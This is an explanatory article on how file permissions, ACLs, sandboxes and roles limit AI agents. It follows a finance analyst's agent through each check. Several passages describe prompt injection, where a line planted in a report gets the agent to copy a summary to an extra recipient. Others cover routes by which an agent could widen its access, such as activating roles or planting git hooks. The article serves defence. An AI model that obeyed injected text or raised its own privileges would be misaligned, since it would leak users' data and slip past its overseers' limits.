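# How file permissions, roles and OAuth scopes limit what AI agents can do

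## What does a permission check look at?

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides which programs may read, change or use what the system holds. When a program tries to open a file, query a database or send a message through an online service, the system that controls that resource compares the request with a record of what it allows, then carries out the request or refuses it. Engineers worked out much of the theory in the 1960s and 1970s for large machines shared by many people, and the same mechanisms now limit what AI agents can do.

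An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, programs or services. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model works through it by calling tools in a loop. For example, Maria, a finance analyst, asks her agent to summarise the reports in the folder /srv/reports and mail the summary to her colleague Alice. The agent has to open files on a file server, find Alice's address in the company's HR system, and send a message through the mail service's API (application programming interface, the set of operations a service offers to other programs). Maria's one request may lead to dozens of requests across the three systems, and each system decides only on the requests it receives.

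### Who is asking, and for what

A resource is anything a system protects, such as a file, a database row, a mailbox or an API operation. An operation is what a program tries to do with the resource, such as read it or write to it. A principal is an entity to which the system grants permissions and whose identity it checks. Maria's user account is a principal. So is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and so is an account that an administrator sets up for an agent. A permission lets a particular principal perform a particular operation on a resource.

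In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the "unit of accountability", meaning that the system holds it responsible for whatever a program does in its name. One person can have several principals, and several people can share one. They describe a user who looks after valuable data and logs in as a different principal for unrelated work, so that a mistake in that work cannot affect the data. They also describe a database that can be changed only with a committee's agreement, using a principal that no member can use alone.

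Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. A password at login is the familiar form of authentication. After login, the system keeps track of the principal by labelling each running program with the principal's identifier, which the program cannot alter. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) illustrates this with an idealised system in which programs exchange messages. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, because the system puts the sender's number at the front. Anybody may know that number, but no other program can send messages under it.

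The label identifies only an account. If Maria's agent runs under her account, its requests carry the same label as her own, so the file server cannot use the label to tell them apart.

With the principal established, a permission check is a function with a yes-or-no result:

`check(principal, operation, resource, conditions) → allow or deny`

The conditions are optional and cover circumstances such as the time of day. For example, a rule can let clerks open a payroll database only during office hours. Current standards keep the same form. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for one piece of software to ask another whether an action is allowed. A request must name a subject (the principal), an action and a resource, and may add a "context", such as the time or the place the request came from. The documentation for Cedar, a language for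 writing access rules, phrases the question as "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?"

### The access matrix

Lampson pictured all the permissions in a system as a table, the access matrix. In its simplest form it has a row for each principal and a column for each resource, and each cell holds the operations which that principal may perform on that resource. For a small corner of Maria's company it might look like this:

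| | /srv/reports | Staff records in the HR system | Maria's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maria** | read | read | read, send |
| **Alice** | read, write | read | none |
| **Backup service** | read | none | read |

If A is the matrix, the check allows a request exactly when the operation is in the set A[principal, resource] and any conditions hold. A request from Maria's account to write to /srv/reports fails because A[Maria, /srv/reports] contains only "read". Maria's agent has no row in the matrix, so the check uses her row for the agent's requests unless someone gives the agent its own account.

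Nobody stores the matrix as a table, because in a real organisation nearly all of its cells are empty. Systems store it by column or by row instead. Each column is an access control list (ACL), which stays with the resource. The ACL for /srv/reports, for example, would give Maria and the backup service read access, and Alice read and write access. Each row lists a principal's capabilities. In access control, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its use, and the term is unrelated to a model's skill. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the ACL to a shop clerk's list of credit customers and the capability to the key of a locked door.

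The clerk has to know who the customer is, but a lock opens for anyone who holds the key, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder warn that accountability can be hard to establish in systems that use capabilities. Laurie (2009), in *Access Control (v0.1)*, points out that a system consults an ACL each time someone exercises a right, so a user removed from the list loses access at the next check, while a capability generally stays the same once a program has it. Laurie also argues, against the common view, that capabilities can do things ACLs can't. With ACLs, Alice can share her file with Bob by adding his name to the file's list. With capabilities, she must also hold one that lets her pass things to Bob, so a designer can prevent the sharing by withholding it. Many systems combine the two methods by checking a list first and then issuing a temporary ticket that later checks accept.

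### Enforcing the matrix

A table of permissions has no effect unless some mechanism enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, describes this mechanism as a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against the recorded permissions. According to the study, a working reference monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

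These requirements are hard to meet. Anderson's report faulted GCOS III, a Honeywell mainframe operating system, because most of it ran in a mode that suspended the hardware's memory checks, and because it was far too big to test completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including supporting software. Operating-system kernels, database servers and API servers now act as reference monitors for the resources they hold, and few of them are small enough to test completely. The idea also assumes that authentication is correct, because a reference monitor given the wrong identity will enforce the wrong row of the matrix.

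Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing such mechanisms, and offered them more as warnings than as absolute rules. Three of the principles matter most for agents.

Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its job needs. The main reason is to limit damage, since an error can affect only what the permissions allow. A second reason is that when someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Maria's task requires reading one folder and one entry in the staff records, and sending one message. Her account almost certainly permits much more, because it has to cover everything else she does at work.

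Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever no rule allows. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, someone cannot work and complains the same day. If the system instead allowed everything except what a rule forbade, a forgotten prohibition would allow unintended access, and in normal use nobody would notice. Cedar follows this principle by allowing a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Designers still differ on how to handle errors. Cedar skips a rule whose evaluation fails, so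 a faulty prohibition can let through a request that another rule permits. Its designers feared that otherwise one bad new rule could make a working application refuse everyone. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt and colleagues, instead refuses by default when an individual evaluation ends in an error.

### The missing input

The file server checks the account, the operation and the file, but not the reason for the request, so it gives the same answer whether the program is preparing a summary for Alice or copying the folder for a competitor. An organisation could add a "purpose" field to the request's context, since the format allows extra attributes, but if the requesting program fills in that field, the stated purpose is only as reliable as the program.

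Laurie wrote that, in reality, "we are never actually controlling the user's access"; systems control programs that act on the user's behalf. Access control could still rest on the user's identity because engineers assumed those programs would faithfully do what the user wanted. In his example, a user picks "Open" in a word processor and chooses a file in a dialog box. The dialog returns the file's name, the word processor asks the operating system to open that file, and the operating system checks whether the user may read it. The check would also pass if the word processor ignored the choice and asked for another of the user's files. In a capability system, the dialog could instead return a capability for the chosen file, and the word processor would have no way to open any other.

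People tolerated this gap because most programs did what their code specified. The backup service in the table can read Maria's mailbox, and its permissions would also let it search the mailbox for personal information. But its code only copies files, and anyone in doubt can read it. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about Android, where an app's developer chooses its permissions from a fixed set and an analyst can examine the code to see whether the app needs them.

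The assumption was in doubt long before language models. Anderson's panel was planning for users who wrote hostile programs of their own, and by 2009 Laurie thought the assumption hopeless on the web, where opening a page can run code from strangers. Both were dealing with programs whose text was fixed, even if nobody had read it, whereas no such text determines an agent's requests. As Wei and Xiong (2026) put it in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, agents "choose what to request", while earlier access control assumed that code the principal trusts had fixed the set of requests. For Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the change is in when the sequence of calls is decided: a conventional system has its possible sequences written into its code, but an agent puts the sequence together as it runs, from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever it has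 read on the way.

That leaves nothing to inspect beforehand. It also makes least privilege harder to apply, because the agent's job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that a developer asks first to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then to summarise the same issue. The agent needs write access to a comment box for the first task but only read access for the second.

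### Maria's request, check by check

Between Maria's sentence and Alice's inbox, the agent's requests meet three kinds of check.

1. **The file server.** The agent lists the folder /srv/reports and opens the reports one after another. The server's operating system compares the account behind each request with the permissions on the folder and the file, including any ACL.
2. **The HR system.** The agent looks up Alice's address. The HR system finds the account's role, a named set of permissions that usually matches a job, and checks whether the role allows reading staff records.
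3. **The mail API.** The agent submits the message together with an access token, a credential that a program presents in place of the user's password. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scope, a label for the kinds of operation it covers, includes sending mail.

Passing one of these checks does not help an agent pass the next. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. In an ordinary set-up, however, no system checks whether the agent may send what it has read. The file server's check ends once the agent has the report's contents, and the mail service has no record of where a message's text came from. None of the three checks receives Maria's sentence, which names one folder and one recipient.

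So the agent can stray from the task without failing a check. It might open a salary file in another folder that Maria's account may also read, or find two people called Alice and pick the wrong one. Someone can also lead it astray deliberately through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic description of the attack's indirect form. Suppose one of the reports contains the line "also copy Bob", an example from Wei and Xiong. If the agent obeys, the mail service receives a valid token and a permitted operation, just as it would for a message to Alice alone, and sends the summary to both.

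Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions in this way, and they disagree about whether a check should consider the user's purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking each call against a stored record of what the user asked for, since no system can observe the user's intention directly. Even without such a record, ordinary checks limit what the injected line can achieve, because however persuasive the text is, the file server will still refuse to open a file that the agent's account does not have permission to read.

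## How does the operating system decide whether an agent may open a file?

That refusal comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program cannot read the disk by itself, so it has to call the kernel to open each file by name.

Linux identifies the account behind such a request by a number, the user ID. Every process (a running program) has one and passes it to any process it starts. Suppose the file server runs Linux and Maria logs in with user ID 1001. Her terminal runs as 1001, so the agent she launches from it also runs as 1001, as does every script the agent writes and runs. The kernel therefore treats them all as Maria. Windows works in much the same way. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex "runs with the permissions of a real user by default", and can do whatever that user can.

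An ordinary process can't switch to another account's ID, so to run the agent under its own account, someone has to start it through a program with administrator rights, such as sudo.

### Nine permission bits

Each file and directory has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, three each for the owner, members of the group and everybody else. Each set of three covers reading (r), writing (w) and executing (x), so `rwxr-x---` lets the owner do all three, lets the group read and execute, and gives others no access. On a directory, r lets a process list the names inside, w lets it add, rename and remove them, and x, called "search" permission, lets it pass through the directory to whatever it contains.

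According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses only one of the three sets of permission bits: the owner's if the process has the owner's user ID, otherwise the group's if the process belongs to the file's group, and the last set in all other cases. So an owner who has removed her own read permission can't read the file, even if everybody else can.

To open /srv/reports/q3.txt, a process also needs search permission on the root directory, /srv and /srv/reports, which the kernel checks before the file's own permission bits. Administrators can therefore close off a whole area by denying search permission on one directory. An account without search permission on /srv/payroll can't open anything by a path that runs through it, whatever the permissions on the files inside.

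The nine bits can set permissions for only one owner and one group. Suppose Alice owns the reports folder and her team, a group named editors, may change its contents, while Maria and the backup service may only read them. The nine bits can't express this, because the last three either shut Maria out or let in everybody on the server. Extra groups help in some cases, but Grünbacher (2003) points out in *POSIX Access Control Lists on Linux* that only root, the administrator account, can create groups or change their members.

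### Access control lists

An ACL removes the limit by letting the owner add entries for particular users and groups. Linux ACLs follow a draft extension to POSIX, a family of standards for Unix-like systems. The draft lost its sponsorship in January 1998 without becoming a standard, but many systems implemented it anyway, including the Linux kernel in November 2002. macOS and Windows use a different design.

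Grünbacher, who helped to build the Linux version, lists six types of entry:

| Type | Example | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | `user::rwx` | the file's owner |
| Named user | `user:maria:r-x` | one other account |
| Owning group | `group::rwx` | members of the file's group |
| Named group | `group:audit:r-x` | members of another group |
| Mask | `mask::rwx` | sets an upper limit for named users and all groups |
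| Others | `other::---` | everybody else |

Suppose an administrator creates an account named "agent" for Maria's agent. The folder already has entries for Maria and the backup service. Alice, as its owner, adds one more:

```
setfacl -m user:agent:r-x /srv/reports
```

The command `getfacl --omit-header /srv/reports` then prints the whole list:

```
user::rwx
user:backup:r-x
user:maria:r-x
user:agent:r-x
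group::rwx
mask::rwx
other::---
```

The first line applies to Alice, and `group::rwx` applies to the editors. Alice did not type the mask line. If nobody supplies a mask, `setfacl` creates one that combines all the permissions in the named-user and group entries, so it initially restricts nothing.

When a process makes a request, the kernel picks the entry that fits the process most closely and then tests whether that entry contains the permissions requested. It looks in this order:

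1. **Owner.** If the process has the owner's user ID, the owner entry decides.
2. **Named users.** Otherwise, if a named-user entry matches the user ID, that entry decides, within the limit of the mask.
3. **Groups.** Otherwise, if the process belongs to the owning group or to any named group, the kernel looks for one matching entry that contains everything requested. If it finds one, the mask must permit the request as well. If it finds none, it refuses.
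4. **Others.** If nothing has matched so far, the entry for others decides.

When the agent tries to save a file in /srv/reports, the kernel finds that its ID isn't Alice's and moves on to `user:agent:r-x`. That entry has no w, so the kernel refuses the write. Adding the agent's account to the editors group, which has rwx, wouldn't help, because the search ends at step 2, before the kernel checks any groups. In the Linux source code, a matching named-user entry sends the permission-checking function straight to the comparison with the mask.

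Because of the same rule, deleting an entry to revoke access can widen it instead. If Alice deletes the agent's entry, the kernel finds no match at step 2, moves on to the groups, and gives the agent the editors' rwx. To block the account, she should keep the entry but remove all its permissions, with `user:agent:---`.

Denying agents access through a group is less reliable. An administrator might put every agent account in one group and give that group an entry with no permissions. The ACL manual page that Adélie Linux distributes calls this bad practice, because certain helper programs can let a process drop its extra groups. The kernel would then use the entry for others, which may allow more access.

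### The mask

Suppose that Alice had given the agent rwx, because an earlier task involved correcting figures in the folder. At the end of the quarter she freezes the folder with the ordinary command `chmod g-w`, which removes write permission from the group bits. On a file with an extended ACL, those bits no longer hold the group's own permissions. They hold the mask. The relevant lines now read:

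```
user:agent:rwx     #effective:r-x
group::rwx         #effective:r-x
mask::r-x
```

Both the agent and the editors have lost write access, although their entries still include it. At the start of the next quarter, Alice runs `chmod g+w` so that her team can work again. This restores the mask to rwx, so the agent can write again too, even though nobody changed or considered its entry.

Grünbacher considers this preservation of entries an important feature. Orlitzky (2019), in *There was an attempt to save Linux filesystem ACLs*, considers it the mistake that made ACLs on Linux unusable. Orlitzky quotes the draft's technical editor, Casey Schaufler, who explained that older programs would record a file's permission bits, set them to zero to lock everyone out, and later restore them, and that access afterwards had to be exactly what it was before. The mask makes this possible, but Orlitzky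 objects that a program trying to loosen the group's permissions loosens those of every masked entry.

Schaufler also described the simpler design that the working group rejected, in which a file with an ACL would ignore the permission bits. That design would also have been risky, because someone who locked a folder with `chmod` would have left the agent's access intact. With the existing design, it is safest to write the limit into the agent's own ACL entry, since an entry of r-x never grants writing, even if the mask changes.

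### Reports that arrive later

Alice's new entry lets the agent list the folder and pass through it, but each report inside has its own ACL. To cover files created later, Alice can attach a default ACL to the folder. The default ACL does not affect access to the folder itself. The kernel copies it to each new file as that file's ACL, and to each new subfolder as both its ACL and its default ACL.

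The obvious command, `setfacl -d -m user:agent:r-x /srv/reports`, would cause an odd problem. If the folder has no default ACL yet, `setfacl` fills in the required entries for the owner, the group and others from the existing list, but it doesn't copy the entries for named users. The agent could then read new reports that Maria herself could not open. Alice has to name everybody:

```
setfacl -d -m user:maria:r-x,user:backup:r-x,user:agent:r-x /srv/reports
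```

Default ACLs apply only when a program creates a file or folder, so a report that Alice moves in from another folder on the same disk keeps its old ACL. Copying a file can also restrict access. In Orlitzky's demonstration, the `cp` command used the original file's group bits as the copy's mask, so an account with an rwx entry could only read the copy. An agent that summarises reports could still work, but one that edits them would fail for no visible reason.

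### Deletion, ownership, root and open files

Deleting a file changes the folder that lists it, so the kernel checks for write and search permission on the folder, not the file. An agent that can't write to a report can still delete or replace it if it can write to the folder. (Shared folders such as /tmp usually have a special bit that limits deletion to the owner of the file or the folder.) In the worked example, the agent can't do this because it has only r-x on /srv/reports. If Alice gave it write access so that it could save its summary there, it could also delete every report, which she can avoid by giving it a separate output folder.

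A file's owner can rewrite its ACL, whatever the list contains. If an agent ran as Alice, an injected instruction could lead it to give another account on the server access to the folder, and that access would remain after the task ended. An agent with its own account can rewrite the ACLs only of files it owns, normally the ones it created.

Root bypasses nearly all of these checks. Linux divides root's privileges into units called capabilities, which are unrelated to the unforgeable references of the same name. One Linux capability lets root skip every file permission check, except that root can execute a file only if at least one of its execute bits is set. ACLs therefore don't limit an agent that runs as root or can use sudo freely.

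*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), part of the kernel's documentation, notes that the kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, but not at each later read or write. If Alice empties the agent's entry while the agent has a report open, the agent can keep reading the report. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut because it relies on the result of an earlier check. To end the access at once, an administrator has to stop the process and any other process that holds the open file. This behaviour also lets a trusted program open one file and hand it to an agent that could not have opened it by name.

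### What an entry cannot express

An ACL entry consists of a type, sometimes a name, and three permissions. Alice can use an entry to let the agent's account read the folder. She can't limit that access to the task of writing this afternoon's summary, because an entry has no field for a task or an expiry date. Read permission covers a whole file, so she can't let the agent read the revenue table but not the salaries on the next page. She also can't allow reading on the condition that the text goes only to her own mailbox. If two agents share an account, she can't give them different permissions.

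Extra work can narrow some of these gaps. A script could add a permission entry when a task starts and remove it afterwards, or Alice could put the revenue table in its own file. No similar workaround can restrict who receives the data.

### Separate accounts for agents on Windows

Desktop systems have begun to create accounts for agents automatically. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced that agents would receive standard accounts separate from the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the preview, which was off by default. An agent could get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow this access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The agent's account could also open any folder that all signed-in users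 could open.

That keeps an agent out of much of the profile, but many people keep nearly everything important in Documents, and the choice covered all six folders together. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes finer controls in an early preview. Developers specify which files and network domains an agent may reach, and Windows enforces those limits on either a single process or a whole session under a separate account. When the agent has its own session, Windows attributes all activity there to the agent's identity, so the logs show which actions were Maria's and which were the agent's. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has adopted the lighter, process-level form.

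OpenAI tried other approaches before settling on separate accounts. Wiesen recounts that the team first considered AppContainer, Windows's native sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python and other programs it selects as it works. The team's first prototype kept the user's account and changed how Windows checked writes. Windows attaches permissions to security identifiers, and software can create an identifier that belongs to no real user. The setup program created one and gave it write access to the project folder. Codex then ran commands with a token that made Windows check each write twice, once for the user and once for a short list of identifiers that included the new one.

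This controlled file writes well but didn't block network access. Windows Firewall can block a user, but it can't single out processes by an invented identifier, so a rule that blocked the agent's commands would also have blocked the user's programs. The prototype instead set environment variables that sent network tools to a dead address, but any program could ignore them. Codex now creates two local accounts and runs each command under one of them. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from one of these accounts. OpenAI keeps a version without the extra accounts as a fallback.

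The new accounts at first had too little access. Windows users can't normally read each other's profile folders, so simple reads failed. OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the user could, so the setup program adds ACL entries that let the sandbox accounts read the user's profile and other locations. The agent can therefore read about as much as the user can, even though it has its own account. A separate account allows narrow permissions, but someone still has to set them up.

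### Kernel limits on an agent that runs as the user

Creating an account takes administrator rights. Landlock, the Linux feature that Salaün documents, lets any process restrict itself without them. The process lists the kinds of operation it wants to control, such as reading and writing files, adds rules that allow them beneath particular folders, and applies the result to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses every listed operation that no rule allows. Processes it starts inherit the restrictions, and they can add further layers but can't remove any. Ordinary permissions continue to apply:

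`access = ordinary permission check AND every Landlock layer`

For example, Maria could start her agent through a small launcher that uses Landlock to allow reading only beneath /srv/reports and the system folders that hold programs. The agent would still run as user 1001, and her permissions would let it open the salary file in another folder, but Landlock would block it. Landlock also requires an ordinary process to give up the ability to gain privileges through programs such as sudo, so the agent couldn't use them to get around the restriction.

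Landlock doesn't restrict files that the process opened before the restrictions took effect. It also can't yet control the system calls that change a file's permission bits, owner or extended attributes. Linux stores ACLs as extended attributes, so an agent confined by Landlock but running as Alice could still rewrite the ACL on her folder.

Coding agents combine several such mechanisms. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt confines a process and its children according to a written profile. On Linux, Bubblewrap gives a process its own restricted view of the file system, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. On Windows, several products run their Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. The arrangements below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, and the makers of the code editor Zed. *Implementing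 a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes those for the coding tool Cursor.

| Agent | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Seatbelt | bubblewrap and seccomp | separate accounts, or WSL2 |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | WSL2 only |
| Cursor | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp | WSL2 |
| Zed | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | WSL only |

These choices change quickly. Codex still used Landlock on Linux in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). It moved to bubblewrap with version 0.115.

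Sandboxing is partly a matter of convenience. Betts and colleagues observe that people who must approve every command soon stop reading what they approve. An agent can work inside Cursor's sandbox without asking for approval, and sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

Codex's defaults suit programming better than they suit Maria's task. Codex can read files almost anywhere and write only in the project folder and temporary folders, but it cannot use the network. Broad read access does limited harm while nothing can leave the machine. But Maria's agent has to reach the mail service, and once she allows that, it can send any salary file it can read. She would also need to restrict which files it can read.

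Even a folder the agent may write to can hold files that other programs will later execute. Git, which keeps a software project's history in a folder named .git, can run scripts from that folder automatically when someone commits a change. If an agent could plant a script there, the script would run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Zed's agent can't write to .git for this reason, and Codex makes .git read-only, along with the folders that hold its own settings.

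A sandbox may also cover only part of an agent. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow Claude Code's own permission rules, so the Read tool may still be able to open a folder that the kernel closes to shell commands. Hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually after a person or a second model approves. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default, but an administrator can make Claude Code exit instead.

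Anthropic's remedy for the partial coverage is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or similar boundary, so that the same limits apply to every tool. According to Willison, Anthropic's Claude Cowork goes further and runs in a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

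## How do roles decide what an agent may do?

Maria's agent also needs Alice's address, which is in the HR system. File permissions can't allow access to addresses while blocking access to salaries stored in the same file, so the HR system has to control that access itself. Like much business software, it uses roles, which are named sets of permissions.

### Why organisations adopted roles

With ACLs, a file's owner normally decides who may use it, so Alice can open her reports folder to anyone. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued that this is wrong for many companies and government offices, where the information staff work with belongs to the organisation. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but must not be able to pass that permission to a nurse. Under role-based access control (RBAC), administrators decide what each role permits and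 who holds it, and users can't hand their permissions to others.

Roles also save work. If 50 analysts need the same 40 permissions, an administrator who grants each one separately has 2,000 grants to maintain. With an "analyst" role, the administrator maintains 40 grants to the role and 50 assignments of people to it, or 90 entries in total. When an analyst changes jobs, the administrator replaces that person's old role assignment with a new one.

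Ferraiolo and Kuhn built their roles from "transactions", each of which is a program together with the data it may use. In their example, a bank teller records deposits and a supervisor corrects them. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, so the bank has to separate the two jobs by controlling which program each person may run, rather than by setting file permissions.

### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

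*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out the model in the form that later work adopted. It has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). The user assignment relation (UA) lists which users hold which roles, and the permission assignment relation (PA) lists which permissions belong to which roles. Both relations are many-to-many, so one user can hold several roles and several roles can include the same permission.

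A session belongs to one user and has some of that user's roles switched on, or "active". For a session s:

```
roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

permissions(s) = union, over every r in roles(s), of { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }
```

The first line means that a session can activate only roles that its user holds. The second means that the session has every permission of each of its active roles. Permissions in this model only allow actions, so activating another role never takes a permission away.

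Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". An administrator can therefore assign roles to an agent's own account, just as to a person's. The US standards bodies ANSI and INCITS adopted a version of the model in 2004, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

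A role resembles a group, such as the editors group that may change Alice's reports. Sandhu and colleagues distinguish the two by what an administrator can easily look up. On a Unix system, two files define who belongs to each group, but finding everything a group may do generally means searching the permissions of every file on the disk. Individual owners also set the permissions on their own files. A role's permissions should be about as easy to list as its members, and a few administrators should control both.

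*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) left the ability to list a role's permissions out of its required core because many well-accepted systems lacked it. A company that plans to give a role to an agent should check that its own system can produce this list.

### Maria's two roles

Maria holds two roles in the HR system. "Analyst" lets her read staff contact details and count staff by department. "Payroll reviewer" lets her read salaries and approve pay changes. The program that starts her agent opens a session with only "analyst" active. The table compares that session with one where both roles are active.

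| The agent's call | Role that permits it | Both roles active | Only "analyst" active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up Alice's address | analyst | allow | allow |
| Count staff by department | analyst | allow | allow |
| Open Bob's salary record | payroll reviewer | allow | deny |
| Approve a pay rise | payroll reviewer | allow | deny |
| Download every employee's address | analyst | allow | allow |

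Leaving one role inactive prevents the agent from accessing salaries, even if it receives an injected instruction to do so. It doesn't stop the last call, because the same permission covers every address.

The protection also depends on who controls activation. The basic model lets users switch their own roles on and off during a session, which suits a person who keeps a powerful role inactive to avoid accidents. But an agent that controls its own session can activate "payroll reviewer" with one more call. To prevent this, the program that starts the agent has to set the active roles, and the HR system has to refuse the agent's requests to change them.

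Role hierarchies let a user run a session with fewer permissions than her most senior role grants. A senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it. Suppose the HR system has a junior role, "employee", which includes reading contact details, and "analyst" inherits from it. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a user can activate any role junior to one she holds, so Maria's agent could run with "employee" alone and be unable to count staff. A drawback of inheritance is that an agent that holds "analyst" also gains any permission an administrator later adds to "employee".

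### Separation of duty

Some tasks are too sensitive for one person to complete. In the usual example, one employee initiates a payment and another authorises it, so that fraud requires at least two people. Ferraiolo and colleagues express such a rule as a set of roles and a number n of at least 2.

Under static separation of duty, no user may hold n or more roles from a given set. If the set is {payment initiator, payment authoriser} and n = 2, nobody can hold both roles. A company with four purchasing roles could choose n = 3, which lets someone hold two of them but not three.

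Dynamic separation of duty limits which roles can be active in a session. Maria could hold both payment roles but not use them together. A limit on each session alone would still let her initiate a payment, log out, and authorise it in her next session. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had earlier described a different dynamic rule that prevents this: a person may use both roles but may never authorise a payment that she initiated. To enforce it, the system has to check who initiated the payment as well as the roles.

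Sandhu and colleagues warn that these rules work only if each user identifier corresponds to exactly one person, since someone with two accounts could hold one of two conflicting roles on each. An agent with its own account gives Maria a second account. She could initiate a payment herself and tell the agent to authorise it. To prevent this, the payment system must record whom each agent works for and count the agent's roles together with that person's. Even agents that work for different people may not be independent, because they could obey the same instruction hidden in an invoice.

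### Roles in a database

Suppose the HR system keeps its records in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. An administrator has created the two roles and an account for the agent, and now sets their permissions:

```
GRANT SELECT (name, email, office) ON staff TO analyst;
GRANT SELECT ON salaries TO payroll_reviewer;
GRANT analyst TO maria_agent;
```

The first command lets analysts read three columns of the staff table. The last adds the agent's account to the "analyst" role. When the agent sends a query, the database server checks these grants before returning any data, and refuses a query on the salaries table.

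Letting the agent log in as Maria and then run `SET ROLE analyst` would be less safe. According to PostgreSQL's manual page *SET_ROLE*, the server then checks ordinary commands as though `analyst` had logged in, but checks any further `SET ROLE` against the account that originally logged in. An agent that can write its own SQL could therefore switch to `payroll_reviewer`, another of Maria's roles.

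Grants cover tables and columns. To limit which rows a role can see, PostgreSQL offers row-level security. As Arch Linux's *CREATE POLICY* manual page explains, an administrator can write a policy for particular commands and roles:

```
ALTER TABLE staff ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY london_staff ON staff
  FOR SELECT TO analyst
  USING (office = 'London');
```

The server now tests the condition in `USING` on each row and shows analysts only the London staff. Roles without a matching policy see no rows at all, which is a fail-safe default. If several policies apply, the result depends on their type. CedarDB's *Reference*, the manual of a database with similar policies (and no connection to the Cedar language), gives the rule:

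`row is visible = at least one permissive policy passes AND every restrictive policy passes`

The server hides rows without reporting an error, which protects the data but can mislead an agent. If the company employs one Alice in London and another in Paris, the agent's search returns only the London one. The agent has no sign that a second Alice exists, so it may send the summary to the wrong person.

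The PostgreSQL manual notes that row security typically doesn't apply to a table's owner, or to commands that affect a whole table, such as `TRUNCATE`, which empties it. Many business applications log in to their database under one account for all users and check roles in their own code. The database then can't distinguish Maria's agent from anybody else, and row policies written for "analyst" have no effect. An agent that connects through such an account, perhaps because a developer reused the application's password, gets the application's access to everybody's records.

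### Roles in a cloud

In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, an administrator assigns a role to a principal for a particular part of the cloud. That part can be a whole subscription (an account that groups a company's cloud resources) or as small as one storage container. Azure calls it the assignment's scope, which is unrelated to the scope of an OAuth token.

If the company keeps old reports in Azure, an administrator could give the agent the role Storage Blob Data Reader on the container that holds them. Azure's storage service then checks the assignment when the agent requests a file. The same role assigned on the subscription would let the agent read every container in it, including any that hold payroll files. Azure combines all of the agent's active role assignments, so a narrow assignment on the reports container doesn't limit a broad one on the subscription.

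In its July 2026 guidance on agents, Microsoft recommends limiting permissions by location, data sensitivity and operation (such as reading, writing or exporting) all at once. It also advises every service to check the agent's roles on each call, even when the software coordinating the agent has already checked them. The guidance includes no measurements of how well these practices work.

### Jobs are stable, but an agent's tasks are not

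RBAC saves work because jobs change slowly. NIST describes roles as relatively stable, while users and permissions may change rapidly. Wei and Xiong object that this stability rests on an unstated assumption that the code running under a role behaves as the role's designers expected. They argue that "An agent executing under a role *writes* what the role means".

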